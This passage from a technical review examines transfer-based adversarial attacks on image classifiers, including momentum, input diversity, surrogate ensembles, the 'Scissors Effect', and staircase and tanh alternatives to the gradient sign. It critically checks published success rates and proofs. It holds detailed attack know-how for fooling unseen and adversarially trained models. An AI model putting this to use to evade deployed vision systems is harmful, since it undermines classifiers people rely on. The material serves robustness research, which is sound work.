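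Zhu and colleagues introduced the decay indicator after finding that five existing attacks, including MI-FGSM, changed pixels by only 10 to 11 on average within a budget of 16. They also reported that more than half of the signs were still changing at the end of the attack. If both findings hold, signs must have flipped much less often earlier in the attack. The average pixel must take fewer than two steps in the wrong direction to end 10 to 11 from its starting value after ten steps of 1.6, so at most about 38% of signs can flip at an average step.

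The table compares success rates for perturbations made on Inception v3 with a budget of 16 and ten iterations. The last target is an adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Gradients per iteration | Inception v4 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 43.6% | 35.7% | 6.2% |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 51.7% | 41.3% | 6.0% |
| MI-FGSM with variance tuning | 21 | 71.7% | 60.2% | 17.5% |
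| Gradient relevance attack | 21 | 87.1% | 79.5% | 39.8% |

The first three rows come from Wang and He and the last from Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues probably copied their figures for variance tuning from Wang and He, since the two sets match to the decimal. The gradient relevance attack also sampled a much wider neighbourhood, with noise of up to 3.5 times the budget, so its lead may come from that, from the weighting or from the decay indicator. The two stronger attacks compute 21 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM, which matters little to an attacker with a fast surrogate but makes the comparison with MI-FGSM uneven.

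More recent tests suggest that these gains depend heavily on the setting. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) reran ten attacks, creating the adversarial images on ResNet-50 and testing them on Swin-B, a transformer. MI-FGSM succeeded on 23.9% of images, NI-FGSM on 23.2%, variance tuning on 22.8% and the gradient relevance attack on 22.6%. The large gains in the table do not appear here, though this is only one pair of models. The software made more difference than the choice of attack. MI-FGSM scored 40.9% on the same pair in another library with different defaults, such as step size and number of iterations.

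### Altering the image or adding surrogates

Another group of methods averages the gradient over changes to the image that should not affect its label. Researchers often compare this with data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images so that it doesn't depend on accidental details. These methods apply the same idea to the perturbation, which has to work on many versions of the image.

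*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed input diversity, which computes the gradient on a randomly resized copy of the image. Half of the time, the attack enlarged the 299-by-299 image to a random size below 330 and padded it with zeros to 330 by 330. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the resizing to the original pixels. Each step therefore uses a slightly different view of the image, and the parts of the gradient that depend on exact pixel positions tend to cancel over the attack. For attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 with a budget of 15, input diversity raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 14.8% to 35.5% and that of MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, from 36.6% to 63.9%. Resizing at every step improved transfer further but lowered success on the surrogate, whose gradients were then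 never computed at the image's original size.

Translation smoothing replaces each pixel's gradient with a weighted average of the gradients around it. A slightly negative gradient can become positive if the gradients around it are positive, so the perturbation has larger patches with the same sign. This is a shortcut for averaging the gradients of many shifted copies of the image, and it is accurate if shifting the image shifts its gradient by the same amount. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combined smoothing with input diversity, and the resulting perturbations, made on four ordinarily trained networks, fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average.

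Alongside NI-FGSM, Lin and colleagues proposed averaging the gradients from five scaled copies of the image, made by dividing every pixel value by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The copies differ in brightness, not size, and the average favours directions that raise the loss at every brightness. They justified this by showing that the loss of four networks stayed nearly level when they multiplied pixel values by factors from 0.1 to 1.3, although their darkest copy, at 0.0625, lies just outside that range. With a budget of 16, a combination of scaled copies, look-ahead, input diversity and translation smoothing fooled adversarially trained networks 93.5% of the time on average, but that figure doesn't show how much the scaling contributed.

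Averaging over several surrogates is the most direct way to find a direction that isn't specific to one network. The attack combines the models' outputs into one loss, so its gradient favours changes that affect several models in the same way, while effects specific to one model partly cancel. Dong and colleagues made perturbations on Inception v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152 together, with a budget of 16, and tested them on Inception v3. With averaged logits, MI-FGSM succeeded on 87.9% of images, compared with 69.8% from the best single surrogate, and even I-FGSM reached 72.1% with all three. Averaging the probabilities or the losses instead lowered MI-FGSM's success rate to 83.3% and 81.9%, respectively.

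A simple average works less well when the surrogates differ greatly. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, argue that convolutional networks and transformers give conflicting gradients because they rely on different parts of an image. In their experiments, masking the areas most important to the convolutional network ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of other convolutional networks by up to 30%, but that of transformers by less than 10%.

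Their attack, NAMEA, therefore computes two gradients at each step, one from the current image and one from a copy in which random noise covers the area most important to the chosen surrogate. The noise forces the second gradient to come from the rest of the image. NAMEA then adds the two, using the second only outside the covered area. Combined with I-FGSM on ImageNet, NAMEA fooled nine transformers at an average rate of 46.7%, compared with 20.3% for a simple ensemble and 32.9% for the best earlier method. On eight convolutional networks, NAMEA averaged 51.0%, the simple ensemble 27.6% and the best earlier method 42.3%. Adding momentum to the simple ensemble narrowed the gap considerably, raising its average to 39.3% on the transformers and 46.3% on the convolutional networks.

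### When resizing weakens the attack

By 2026, input diversity had become nearly standard in transfer attacks. Jiang and Chen found that it often weakens the attack when the surrogate is a robust, adversarially trained model. They ran MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16 and ten steps, with and without random resizing, and averaged the success rate over four ordinary target models, including both convolutional networks and transformers.

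| Surrogate | Without resizing | With resizing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 65.7% |

On every target, resizing raised the attack's success rate with the ordinary surrogate and lowered it with the robust one. Both changes grow with the probability of resizing, and Jiang and Chen named the result the Scissors Effect after the shape of the two curves. The robust surrogate is still the better choice even with resizing, but a researcher who uses it to test a model and leaves resizing on by default will overestimate the model's robustness.

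Very little adversarial training of the surrogate is enough to reverse the effect of resizing against some targets. Jiang and Chen compared ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in their training budget, with Swin-B as the target. Resizing raised the attack's success rate by 13.0 percentage points with the ordinary surrogate, but lowered it by 5.5 points with one trained at a budget of just 0.5 and by 12.5 points at a budget of 2. Against another transformer, ViT-B, resizing clearly lowered the success rate only at training budgets of 2 or more. The choice of surrogate mattered far more than resizing. Without resizing, MI-FGSM fooled Swin-B on 41.2% of images with the ordinary surrogate and 88.4% with the one trained at 0.5.

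To find the cause, Jiang and Chen tested the two parts of input diversity separately. Resizing and shifting the image both helped with ordinary surrogates, but with robust surrogates resizing lowered the result by 9.7 points and shifting lowered it by 2.3. They propose that resizing moves any model's gradient away from its original direction, and that the benefit outweighs this harm only when the gradient is noisy and averaging can remove some of the noise.

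The measurements largely fit this explanation. On both versions of ResNet-50, the average gradient over 20 resized copies differed from the original gradient by a little over 90% of the original's length. For the ordinary network, this average had only 6% as much variance as a single gradient without resizing. For the robust network, it had 38% more variance than the single gradient, because the random resizing added more variation than it removed. The attack uses one resized copy per step, not 20, so these figures describe the gradients more than the attack.

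Resizing should help transfer if it brings the signs of the surrogate's gradient closer to those of the target's. At the original image, the cosine similarity between the two sets of signs rose by only 0.0053 on average for the ordinary surrogate and fell by 0.0004 for robust ones, and only two of the nine robust pairs showed a change clearly different from zero. Over the ten steps of the attack, however, average sign agreement rose where resizing helped and fell where it hurt on all eight pairs of models tested. For individual images the correlation was weak (median 0.22), so sign agreement is a much better guide to whether resizing helps or hurts than to the size of the effect.

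An attacker without access to the target can't measure sign agreement, so Jiang and Chen predict the effect of resizing from the surrogate alone. They use the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient at an image and its gradients at points within one pixel level. This was about 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the robust one. They decided in advance to switch resizing off when the similarity was above 0.92. This rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect for all seven new ImageNet surrogates, although one of the effects was too small to distinguish from zero.

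The rule was right for 21 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, no more often than checking whether the surrogate had adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs where resizing never changed success by more than 1.5 points, it was right for only three of seven surrogates. It also failed for a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 8. That model's gradients were as noisy as an ordinary network's, but resizing still lowered success by 6.6 points. This counts against the proposed explanation too, since averaging should have helped there.

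## What is lost when only the sign is kept

The attacks in the previous section stabilize the gradient but still take its sign. Other researchers object to taking the sign at all, because it discards the sizes of the gradient's entries. Cheng and colleagues argue that a step along the gradient raises the loss more than a sign step of the same length. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) adds that ignoring the sizes turns the perturbation away from the target model's gradient, which reduces transfer. All five people who wrote it also worked on Cheng's paper, so the two papers are not independent support.

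### The angle between a gradient and its sign

The usual measure of the distortion is the cosine similarity between g and sign(g). Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up gives the sum of the absolute values, ‖g‖₁. The sign vector has n entries of size 1, so its L2 length is √n, provided that no gradient entry is exactly zero. Therefore

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂).

The cosine between the gradient (0.5, 0.1) and its sign vector is 0.6 / (1.414 × 0.510), or about 0.83. The cosine is 1 only when every entry of the gradient has the same size. It falls towards 1/√n, where n is the number of entries, as one entry becomes much larger than the rest. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, this limit is about 0.0026.

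| Gradient | Cosine with its sign | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| All entries the same size | 1 | 0° |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.83 | 33.7° |
| Entries from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero | 0.80 | 37° |
| Average over 1,000 ImageNet images | 0.64 | 50° |
| One entry of 1 and 999 entries of 0.01 | 0.33 | 71° |

Zhang and colleagues measured the ImageNet value at the first iteration of an attack on three networks combined. Cheng and colleagues averaged over all iterations of I-FGSM on four single networks and got 0.59 to 0.63. Real image gradients are therefore more uneven than Gaussian ones. At a cosine of 0.64, the standard deviation of the entries' sizes is 1.2 times their mean.

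*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) objects that in two dimensions the sign allows only eight directions. Four of those need a gradient entry of exactly zero, which almost never happens. But the number of directions doubles with every added pixel, so for a real image the count alone doesn't show how much is lost. The angle to the gradient is more informative, and even for the closest direction it is typically about 50°.

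A low cosine does not make the sign a bad choice under an L∞ limit. The last gradient in the table is the earlier example where the sign step's predicted gain was ten times that of the scaled gradient.

### Ten steps with a constant gradient

Cheng and colleagues write the total rise in the loss as a sum over iterations. Each step contributes its L2 length times the length of the gradient times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the step and the gradient. A step along the gradient has a cosine of 1, so its predicted gain is 1/cos θ times that of a sign step of equal length at angle θ. If the sign step's cosine is 0.64, the gradient step's predicted gain is 56% larger.

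The gradient step has to move some pixels by more than α to match the sign step's length. For the gradient (0.5, 0.1), the sign step is (α, α) and the gradient step of the same length is about (1.39α, 0.28α). The predicted gain is 0.60α for the sign step and 0.72α for the gradient step.

The problem is that the attack must stay within a limit on the change to each pixel, not on the L2 length of the whole perturbation. Suppose α = ε/10 and the gradient stays at (0.5, 0.1) for ten steps.

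| Steps taken | First pixel, gradient steps | Second pixel, gradient steps | Total gain, gradient steps | Total gain, sign steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39α | 0.28α | 0.72α | 0.60α |
| 7 | 9.71α | 1.94α | 5.05α | 4.20α |
| 8 | 10α (the limit) | 2.22α | 5.22α | 4.80α |
| 9 | 10α | 2.50α | 5.25α | 5.40α |
| 10 | 10α | 2.77α | 5.28α | 6.00α |

The gradient steps raise the loss more through step eight, when the first pixel reaches its limit. After that only the second pixel can move, and it would not reach its limit until step 37. The sign steps are ahead from step nine and bring both pixels to the limit at step ten. No attack could raise the loss further here, because ε · sign(g) is the exact solution when the gradient is constant.

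Cheng and colleagues recognise that clipping complicates their argument, but reply that a partly clipped gradient step usually stays closer to the gradient than a sign step does. They conclude that gradient steps still gain more in total. In this example, gradient steps do not gain more in total. At step nine, the clipped gradient step is (0, 0.28α), which is 79° from the gradient, compared with 33.7° for the sign step.

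The results of one-step experiments also depend on how the size of the perturbation is limited. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared raw-gradient and sign perturbations on 100 images and five ImageNet networks. At equal root-mean-square change (an L2 measure), the raw-gradient perturbations transferred better. For attacks from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, every image transferred with a change below 80.9 along the gradient, while the sign direction needed up to 86.6. This independently supports the claim about steps of equal length, at least for a single large step.

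The result is reversed under the L∞ limit. Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Agarwal and others in which the signed gradient clearly outperformed the raw gradient in FGSM. The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues let the most sensitive pixels move much further than the rest, which a limit on each pixel prevents.

### When the gradient changes between iterations

If the gradient is constant, steps along its sign do better by the end of the attack than steps along the gradient itself. Gradient steps can do better only if the gradient changes during the attack or the surrogate's gradient differs from the target's.

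Gradients change a great deal during an attack. Cheng and colleagues took length-matched gradient steps on Inception v3 and checked three iterations, the last being the tenth. At most 0.8% of pixel values were over the budget at any of them. If the gradient had stayed constant, every pixel value whose gradient was larger in magnitude than the root-mean-square would have exceeded the budget by the tenth iteration. For Gaussian gradients, that would be about 32% of pixel values.

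The length of I-FGSM's perturbations also suggests that the typical pixel moves back and forth almost at random. Cheng and colleagues report an L2 length of 20.2 on Inception v3, apparently with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. On a 0-to-255 scale, that is a root-mean-square change of about 5 within a budget of 16. Ten steps of 1.6, each randomly up or down, would give 5.1.

This weakens the objection based on clipping, because few pixels get near the limit. But it also weakens the original argument, which assumes that the gradient changes little within a small region. If the gradients at consecutive steps are nearly unrelated, the loss is far from linear even over a single step, and the predicted 56% advantage may not appear. An attack that uses so little of its budget might also improve just by taking larger steps, whatever their direction.

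Momentum brings the attack closer to the constant-gradient case because the running sum changes more slowly than the gradient. With momentum, 15% of values went past the budget at the tenth iteration. Length-matched gradient steps had a clear advantage over sign steps on ordinarily trained targets without momentum, but little or none with it, as the ten-step example would suggest.

Research on training offers a more general account of when the sign is better. In training, sign descent moves every parameter by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, compared it with ordinary gradient descent using two constants that bound how fast the gradient can change. L₂ uses L2 length for both the step and the change in the gradient. L∞ uses the largest change to any entry for the step, and the L1 norm for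 the change in the gradient. Each method, with its best step size, is guaranteed to improve the loss by at least

‖g‖₂² / (2L₂) for a gradient step, and ‖g‖₁² / (2L∞) for a sign step.

Dividing the second guarantee by the first gives n · cos²θ · L₂/L∞, where θ is again the angle between the gradient and its sign. L∞ can lie anywhere between L₂ and n times L₂. If cos θ is 0.64, then cos²θ is 0.41, and the sign step has the better guarantee unless L∞ is more than 0.41n times L₂.

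Balles and colleagues found two properties of the Hessian that keep L∞ low. This matrix records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. Sign descent does well when the Hessian is concentrated on its diagonal, so that moving one parameter mostly changes that parameter's own gradient. It also does well when the loss curves much more sharply in a few directions than on average. For example, suppose the diagonal holds a tenth of the Hessian's total absolute value and the curvature has the same sign in every direction. At a cosine of 0.64, their bound then favours sign descent once the sharpest curvature exceeds about 24 times the average.

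Both properties are reportedly common when training deep networks. But an attack changes pixels instead of parameters, and neighbouring pixels pass through the same filters, so the Hessian with respect to the pixels could be much less diagonal. The guarantees also describe the worst case for an unconstrained search, while an attack has a perturbation budget and takes few steps.

As in the ten-step example, which method ranks higher depends on the measure. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) shows that judging both methods by the L2 norm of the gradient makes the bound for sign descent worse than the bound for gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of parameters. It treats this as a bias in the comparison, because each method is steepest descent under a different norm. *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) uses the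 L1 norm instead and proves that, without noise, gradient descent needs more computation than sign descent on the hardest functions it considers, by a factor equal to the number of dimensions.

Keeping only the sign can also help when the gradient is noisy. *signSGD* (2018) uses density, ‖g‖₁² / (n‖g‖₂²), to measure how evenly a gradient is spread across its entries. This is the square of the cosine above. Its analysis suggests that the sign is more robust when the gradient is dense and the noise affects only a few entries, because a very noisy entry can't move any further than the rest. When the gradient is sparse, ordinary gradient descent should cope better. Training gradients appear to be dense, both in *signSGD*'s run on CIFAR-10 and in the work cited by *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026).

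Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet gradients have a density of about 0.41, much closer to dense than to sparse. In a transfer attack, the noise would be whatever is specific to the surrogate model. Keeping only the sign protects the attack from this noise if it appears as a few very large entries, but harms the attack if the large entries are the ones that models have in common.

### Do models share gradient magnitudes?

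Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of discarding gradient size by comparing attack steps with the gradient of a network that the attack had not used. They made perturbations on three of four networks at a time and used the fourth as the target. Their graded step keeps the sign but gives each pixel a weight between roughly 0 and 2, based on how its gradient ranks in size. On average, the graded step's cosine similarity with the target's gradient was 37.8% higher than the sign step's.

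This is good evidence that the magnitudes carry some shared information. If the surrogate's magnitudes carried no information about the target, the uneven weights would lengthen the step without improving its direction, and its cosine with the target's gradient would fall by about 13%. The two attacks follow different paths and so compute their gradients at different images, but that seems unlikely to account for so large a difference.

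Much of the improvement may simply come from following the surrogate's gradient more closely. Grading the step raised its cosine with that gradient from 0.64 to 0.84, an increase of 31%. If the target's gradient were a multiple of the surrogate's plus an unrelated remainder, the step's cosine with the target's gradient would also rise by 31%. The surrogate's raw gradient, which has a cosine of 1 with itself, would then match the target's gradient even more closely.

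Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoid copying the surrogate's gradient exactly. They argue that this would overfit, because the target only resembles the surrogate. This could happen if, for example, the surrogate's gradient were (0.5, 0.1) and the target's were (0.4, 0.15). Both gradients are larger in the first component, but by less in the target's.

| Step | Cosine with the surrogate's gradient | Cosine with the target's gradient |
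|---|---|---|
| Sign, (1, 1) | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Graded, (1.5, 0.5) | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Raw gradient, (0.5, 0.1) | 1 | 0.987 |

The graded step agrees best with the target because it reduces the contrast between the two pixels. Zhang and colleagues compared the sign and the graded step with the target's gradient but did not compare the raw gradient with it, so it is unclear whether real networks differ in this way.

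*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also claims that a sign step deviates more from the target's gradient than a rescaled step does, but supports this with a drawing of a two-dimensional case, not a measurement.

The gradients of different models align only weakly. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were nearly perpendicular to each other. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine of 0.024 between surrogate and target gradients in an attack with momentum, compared with 0.185 among the surrogates themselves. The paper's method, designed to find weaknesses common to all the surrogates, raised the cosine between surrogate and target gradients to 0.032.

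With a cosine of 0.024, a step along the surrogate's gradient is predicted to affect the target only 2.4% as much as an equally long step along the target's own gradient. That cosine is still well above the 0.0026 or so typical of two random directions in 150,528 dimensions, although the real spread is wider because neighbouring pixels are related. If Zhang and colleagues' sign steps began at a similar level, an improvement of 37.8% would raise the cosine from 0.024 to 0.033.

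Small differences in agreement might still matter. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the cosine between gradients almost perfectly predicted how well attacks transferred between arrangements of defences around LeNet, a small convolutional network. These arrangements were variants of one small system, so the relationship may be weaker between separately designed ImageNet models.

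Agreement with the surrogate's gradient is a less reliable guide to transfer. One of Cheng and colleagues' momentum attacks replaces the sign with a scaled and clipped gradient. Its steps on Inception v3 had a lower cosine with the gradient than MI-FGSM's (0.60 against 0.64), but it fooled Inception v4 on more images (59.0% against 55.1%). Its perturbations were also 7% longer. Without momentum, the same kind of scaling made perturbations about 1.7 times as long as I-FGSM's, so the better transfer there can't be attributed to direction alone.

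The L∞ limit also restricts how much gradient magnitudes can help, even when models share them. The reasoning behind FGSM still applies when the attacker can only guess at the target's gradient. For a small perturbation, the best choice is to move each pixel by the full ε in the direction expected to raise the target's loss, however small the expected increase. A large surrogate gradient may make the attacker more confident about the direction, but the pixel still can't move by more than ε.

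Magnitudes can therefore help mainly by changing the path the attack takes. Han and colleagues give the example of a gradient of (0.8, 10⁻⁸), which the sign turns into (1, 1), although (1, 0) would be much closer to the gradient's direction. The second pixel takes a full step of α on almost no evidence. If that step is wrong and the next nine are right, the pixel ends 8α from its starting value. If it had stayed unchanged for that first iteration, it would have ended 9α away.

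## Graded versions of the sign

Graded methods move each pixel in the direction given by the sign of its gradient but vary the length of the step, so that pixels with small gradients change less. The staircase sign method of Zhang and colleagues sets the length by ranking the pixels by gradient size. Another method replaces the sign with the smooth function tanh and adjusts each pixel's step using that pixel's earlier gradients.

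### How the staircase method works

Each iteration of the staircase method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, as in I-FGSM.
2. Rank the pixels by the size of their gradient, ignoring the sign, and cut the ranking into K equal groups.
3. Give the groups the weights 1/K, 3/K, 5/K and so on, from the smallest gradients to the largest. The top weight is 2 − 1/K.
4. Move each pixel by α times its weight in the direction of its sign, then clip.

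With Wₜ as the list of weights and ⊙ as entry-by-entry multiplication, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · Wₜ ⊙ sign(gₜ)).

If K is 1, every weight is 1 and the method is I-FGSM. For any K, the weights average 1, so the average step is α and the attacker can still set α from the budget and the number of iterations.

The weights depend only on rank, so multiplying the whole gradient by 1,000 doesn't change the step. This avoids the scale problem of raw-gradient steps, and a pixel with an enormous gradient can't move more than twice as far as it would in a sign step. But the method also ignores how large the differences between gradients are. With K = 2, for example, the gradients (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.49) both give the step (1.5α, 0.5α).

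The table shows the case K = 4 with a budget of 16 and 20 iterations, so α is 0.8. Its values are for a pixel that stays in one group and always moves in the same direction.

| Group | Weight | Step | Distance from the starting value after 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gradients | 0.25 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Second quarter | 0.75 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Third quarter | 1.25 | 1.0 | 16 (the limit, reached at step 16) |
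| Largest gradients | 1.75 | 1.4 | 16 (the limit, reached at step 12) |

I-FGSM would bring all four groups to the limit at step 20. The staircase method leaves half of the pixels short of it, so the average change is 12 instead of 16. The gain in loss shrinks by a smaller proportion, because the pixels that fall short have the smallest gradients. If the gradient is constant and its entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the predicted gain is about 8% lower than with the sign.

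### Do the perturbations reach the limit?

Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that their perturbations still use the full budget ε. They assume that a pixel's weight at each iteration is an independent random draw, with all K weights equally likely. They also drop the sign from the sum, which amounts to assuming that every step changes the pixel in the same direction. The expected weight is 1, so the expected total after T steps is α · T = ε.

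Taken literally, the claim is weak, because a single pixel at the limit puts the whole perturbation at the edge. The number of pixels that use their budget matters more to an attacker.

Even under the proof's assumptions, a little under half of the pixels don't reach the limit of 16 when K = 4 and the attack runs for 20 iterations. A pixel's total change before clipping has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. Clipping then reduces the changes that exceed the limit, which lowers the average change to about 15.2.

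The assumption of independent weights is also doubtful. If part of an image has little effect on a network's output, the gradients there will probably be small for several consecutive iterations, and its pixels will repeatedly fall in the lower groups. The table above shows the extreme case, in which a pixel in the lowest group uses only a quarter of its budget. With K = 64, such a pixel would move 0.25 over the whole attack.

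A constant gradient sign at each pixel is also unrealistic. Cheng and colleagues' measurements suggest that a typical pixel moves back and forth almost at random. If so, 20 sign steps of 0.8 would give a root-mean-square change of 3.6. Staircase steps with independent weights and K = 4 would give 4.1, because the long steps raise the mean square more than the short ones lower it. Grading therefore makes the perturbation smaller when gradients are steady and slightly larger when they are not, which complicates comparisons of transfer.

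### Results on undefended models

Zhang and colleagues focused on targeted attacks. They used 1,000 images with preset target classes, a budget of 16, 20 iterations and K = 64. As in their gradient comparison, they used three of four networks (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152) as surrogates and held out the fourth as the target. Here they averaged the surrogates' logits. The table shows the success rate on the held-out network, averaged over the four choices of that network.

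| Attack | With the sign | With the staircase |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| Translation smoothing | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Input diversity | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Input diversity and translation smoothing | 11.6% | 23.8% |
| Patch-wise attack | 14.4% | 19.8% |
| Patch-wise attack, input diversity and translation smoothing | 37.4% | 41.3% |

The patch-wise attack takes much longer steps and passes on any change beyond the budget to neighbouring pixels. Across the ten attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, the staircase raised success on the held-out network by an average of 5.1 percentage points, from about 13%. The gain for MI-FGSM was only 0.2 points. Even a staircase with two groups helped, and the gains levelled off near K = 64.

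The largest gains came with input diversity. Zhang and colleagues argue that the sign makes poor use of gradients from randomly resized images. The short attack may also have contributed, since it ran for only 20 iterations, while Wang and colleagues allow 300 for a targeted attack. With input diversity, the sign attack produced the target class on the individual surrogates only 79.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the staircase, so many sign attacks had not finished even on the models whose gradients they used. A longer run might close part of the gap.

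Unfinished attacks can't explain all of the improvement in transfer, though. Plain I-FGSM fooled the combined surrogates on essentially every image with either kind of step, but the staircase still raised its transfer rate from 0.8% to 2.8%.

Success also depended heavily on which network was held out. With input diversity, the staircase raised success on Inception v3 from 15.4% to 28.8%. On ResNet-152, where all three surrogates belonged to the Inception family, it raised success from 3.2% to 8.6%, a larger relative gain.

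Zhang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with one surrogate and ten iterations. I-FGSM perturbations made on Inception v3 fooled five other undefended networks an average of 22.9% of the time using the sign and 32.9% using the staircase. These rates were 41.0% and 53.7% with input diversity, and 46.9% and 61.6% with averaging over scaled copies of the image.

Other researchers also found gains, but smaller ones. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the staircase raised the average success rate of I-FGSM on seven undefended targets from 19.6% to 25.0%. The gain was 9.1 percentage points on the convolutional network VGG-16 and 2.0 points on the transformer ViT. Han and colleagues added the staircase to a much stronger attack, which combined momentum with three ways of altering the image, and found gains of 1.2 to 4.3 points on undefended targets. That attack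 already succeeded on 74% to 88% of images without the staircase, so there was less room for improvement.

### Grading without ranking

Han and colleagues object that ranking the pixels at every iteration slows the attack sharply. Sorting S numbers takes on the order of S log S operations, while applying a simple formula to each one takes on the order of S. Zhang and colleagues consider the extra computation almost negligible compared with running the network.

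Sorting once per iteration should add little computation, since sorting one image of 299 by 299 pixels needs roughly 5 million comparisons, while a single pass through a network like Inception v3 takes billions of operations. But the published algorithm finds the K group boundaries one at a time, and a program that sorted the pixels again for each boundary would sort them 64 times per iteration.

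The alternative that Han and colleagues propose gives each pixel the weight

c / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = (log₂|gᵢ| − mean) / standard deviation.

The mean and standard deviation are those of log₂|g| over all pixels, and c is 2. A pixel whose log₂|g| equals the mean gets a weight of 1. The weight is 1.46 at one standard deviation above the mean and 0.54 at one below. The weights stay between 0 and 2, as in the staircase, but change smoothly.

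For (0.8, 10⁻⁸), the gradient that Han and colleagues used to criticise the sign, this rule gives (1.46, 0.54), so the second pixel still moves more than half a step. Any two unequal gradients give these same weights when there are two pixels, because the values always lie one standard deviation either side of their mean. The rule can distinguish more finely between the pixels of a real image.

It raised the success rate of I-FGSM examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4 from 21.7% to 31.4%. Han and colleagues also compared it with a 64-group staircase inside the stronger attack. The two success rates differed by at most 1.2 percentage points on all 12 pairs of surrogate and undefended target. The exact shape of the grading seems to matter little, at least when both curves raise the weight steadily from near 0 to near 2.

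### Replacing the sign with tanh

Zou, Duan and colleagues aimed for perturbations that were more transferable and harder to see in *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020, published at the AAAI conference in 2022). They argued that taking full steps for tiny gradients enlarges the perturbation. Their method, AI-FGTM, therefore replaces the sign function with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh).

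The function tanh(z) is almost equal to z when z is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when z is large. For example, tanh(0.1) is about 0.10, tanh(1) about 0.76 and tanh(3) about 0.995. A pixel with a large input therefore moves almost as far as it would in a sign step, while one with a small input moves very little.

Raw image gradients are usually so small that tanh would leave them almost unchanged, and the image would barely move. AI-FGTM therefore rescales them first, using a modified form of Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks. For each pixel it keeps a running sum m of gradients and a running sum v of squared gradients, both starting at zero:

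mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + μ₁ · gₜ

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + μ₂ · gₜ²

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + αₜ · tanh(λ · mₜ₊₁ / (√vₜ₊₁ + δ)))

The constant δ, set to 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Zou and colleagues chose μ₁ = 1.5, μ₂ = 1.9 and λ = 1.3. The step sizes αₜ grow during the attack and add up to the budget. With a budget of 16 and ten iterations, they rise from about 0.91 to 1.91.

### What the two curves do to small gradients

The tanh curve itself preserves small gradient values, as Zou and colleagues say, but the division by √v largely removes the differences in size before tanh is applied. At the first iteration, m is 1.5g and √v is about 1.38|g|, so the size of g cancels. The input to tanh is about 1.41 or −1.41 for every pixel, so the first step is a sign step in which every pixel moves by 0.89 of the step size.

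This assumes that the gradient is much larger than δ. The paper's update rule, used above, adds δ after taking the square root, but its earlier description of Adam puts δ inside the root. That version would produce quite different steps for small gradients, because the square root of 10⁻⁸ is 0.0001. A pixel with a gradient of 0.00001 would move by only 0.19 of the first step size.

In later iterations, the input to tanh depends mainly on how consistently a pixel's gradient has pointed in one direction. The table compares a pixel whose gradient is weak but steady with one whose gradient is 100 times as large but keeps changing direction. It uses the update rule above and a staircase with K = 4, and assumes the first pixel is always in the lowest group and the second always in the highest. It gives movements as multiples of the step size.

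| Iteration | Weak gradient (millionths) | Staircase | tanh method | Strong gradient (millionths) | Staircase | tanh method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.89 | +100 | +1.75 | +0.89 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.96 | −100 | −1.75 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.99 | +100 | +1.75 | +0.67 |

After three iterations, the staircase has moved the weak pixel less than half as far from its starting value as the strong one, while the tanh method has moved it nearly twice as far. The staircase compares a pixel with the other pixels in the same iteration, but the tanh method compares it with its own past. In this respect the tanh method is closer to the gradient relevance attack's decay indicator, which shortens the steps of pixels that keep reversing direction.

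The two methods address different weaknesses of the sign. The staircase should help if the pixels with the largest gradients on the surrogate also tend to affect the target model most. The tanh method should help if changing a pixel whose updates keep reversing does little for the attack, whatever the size of its gradient.

### Does tanh make attacks less visible?

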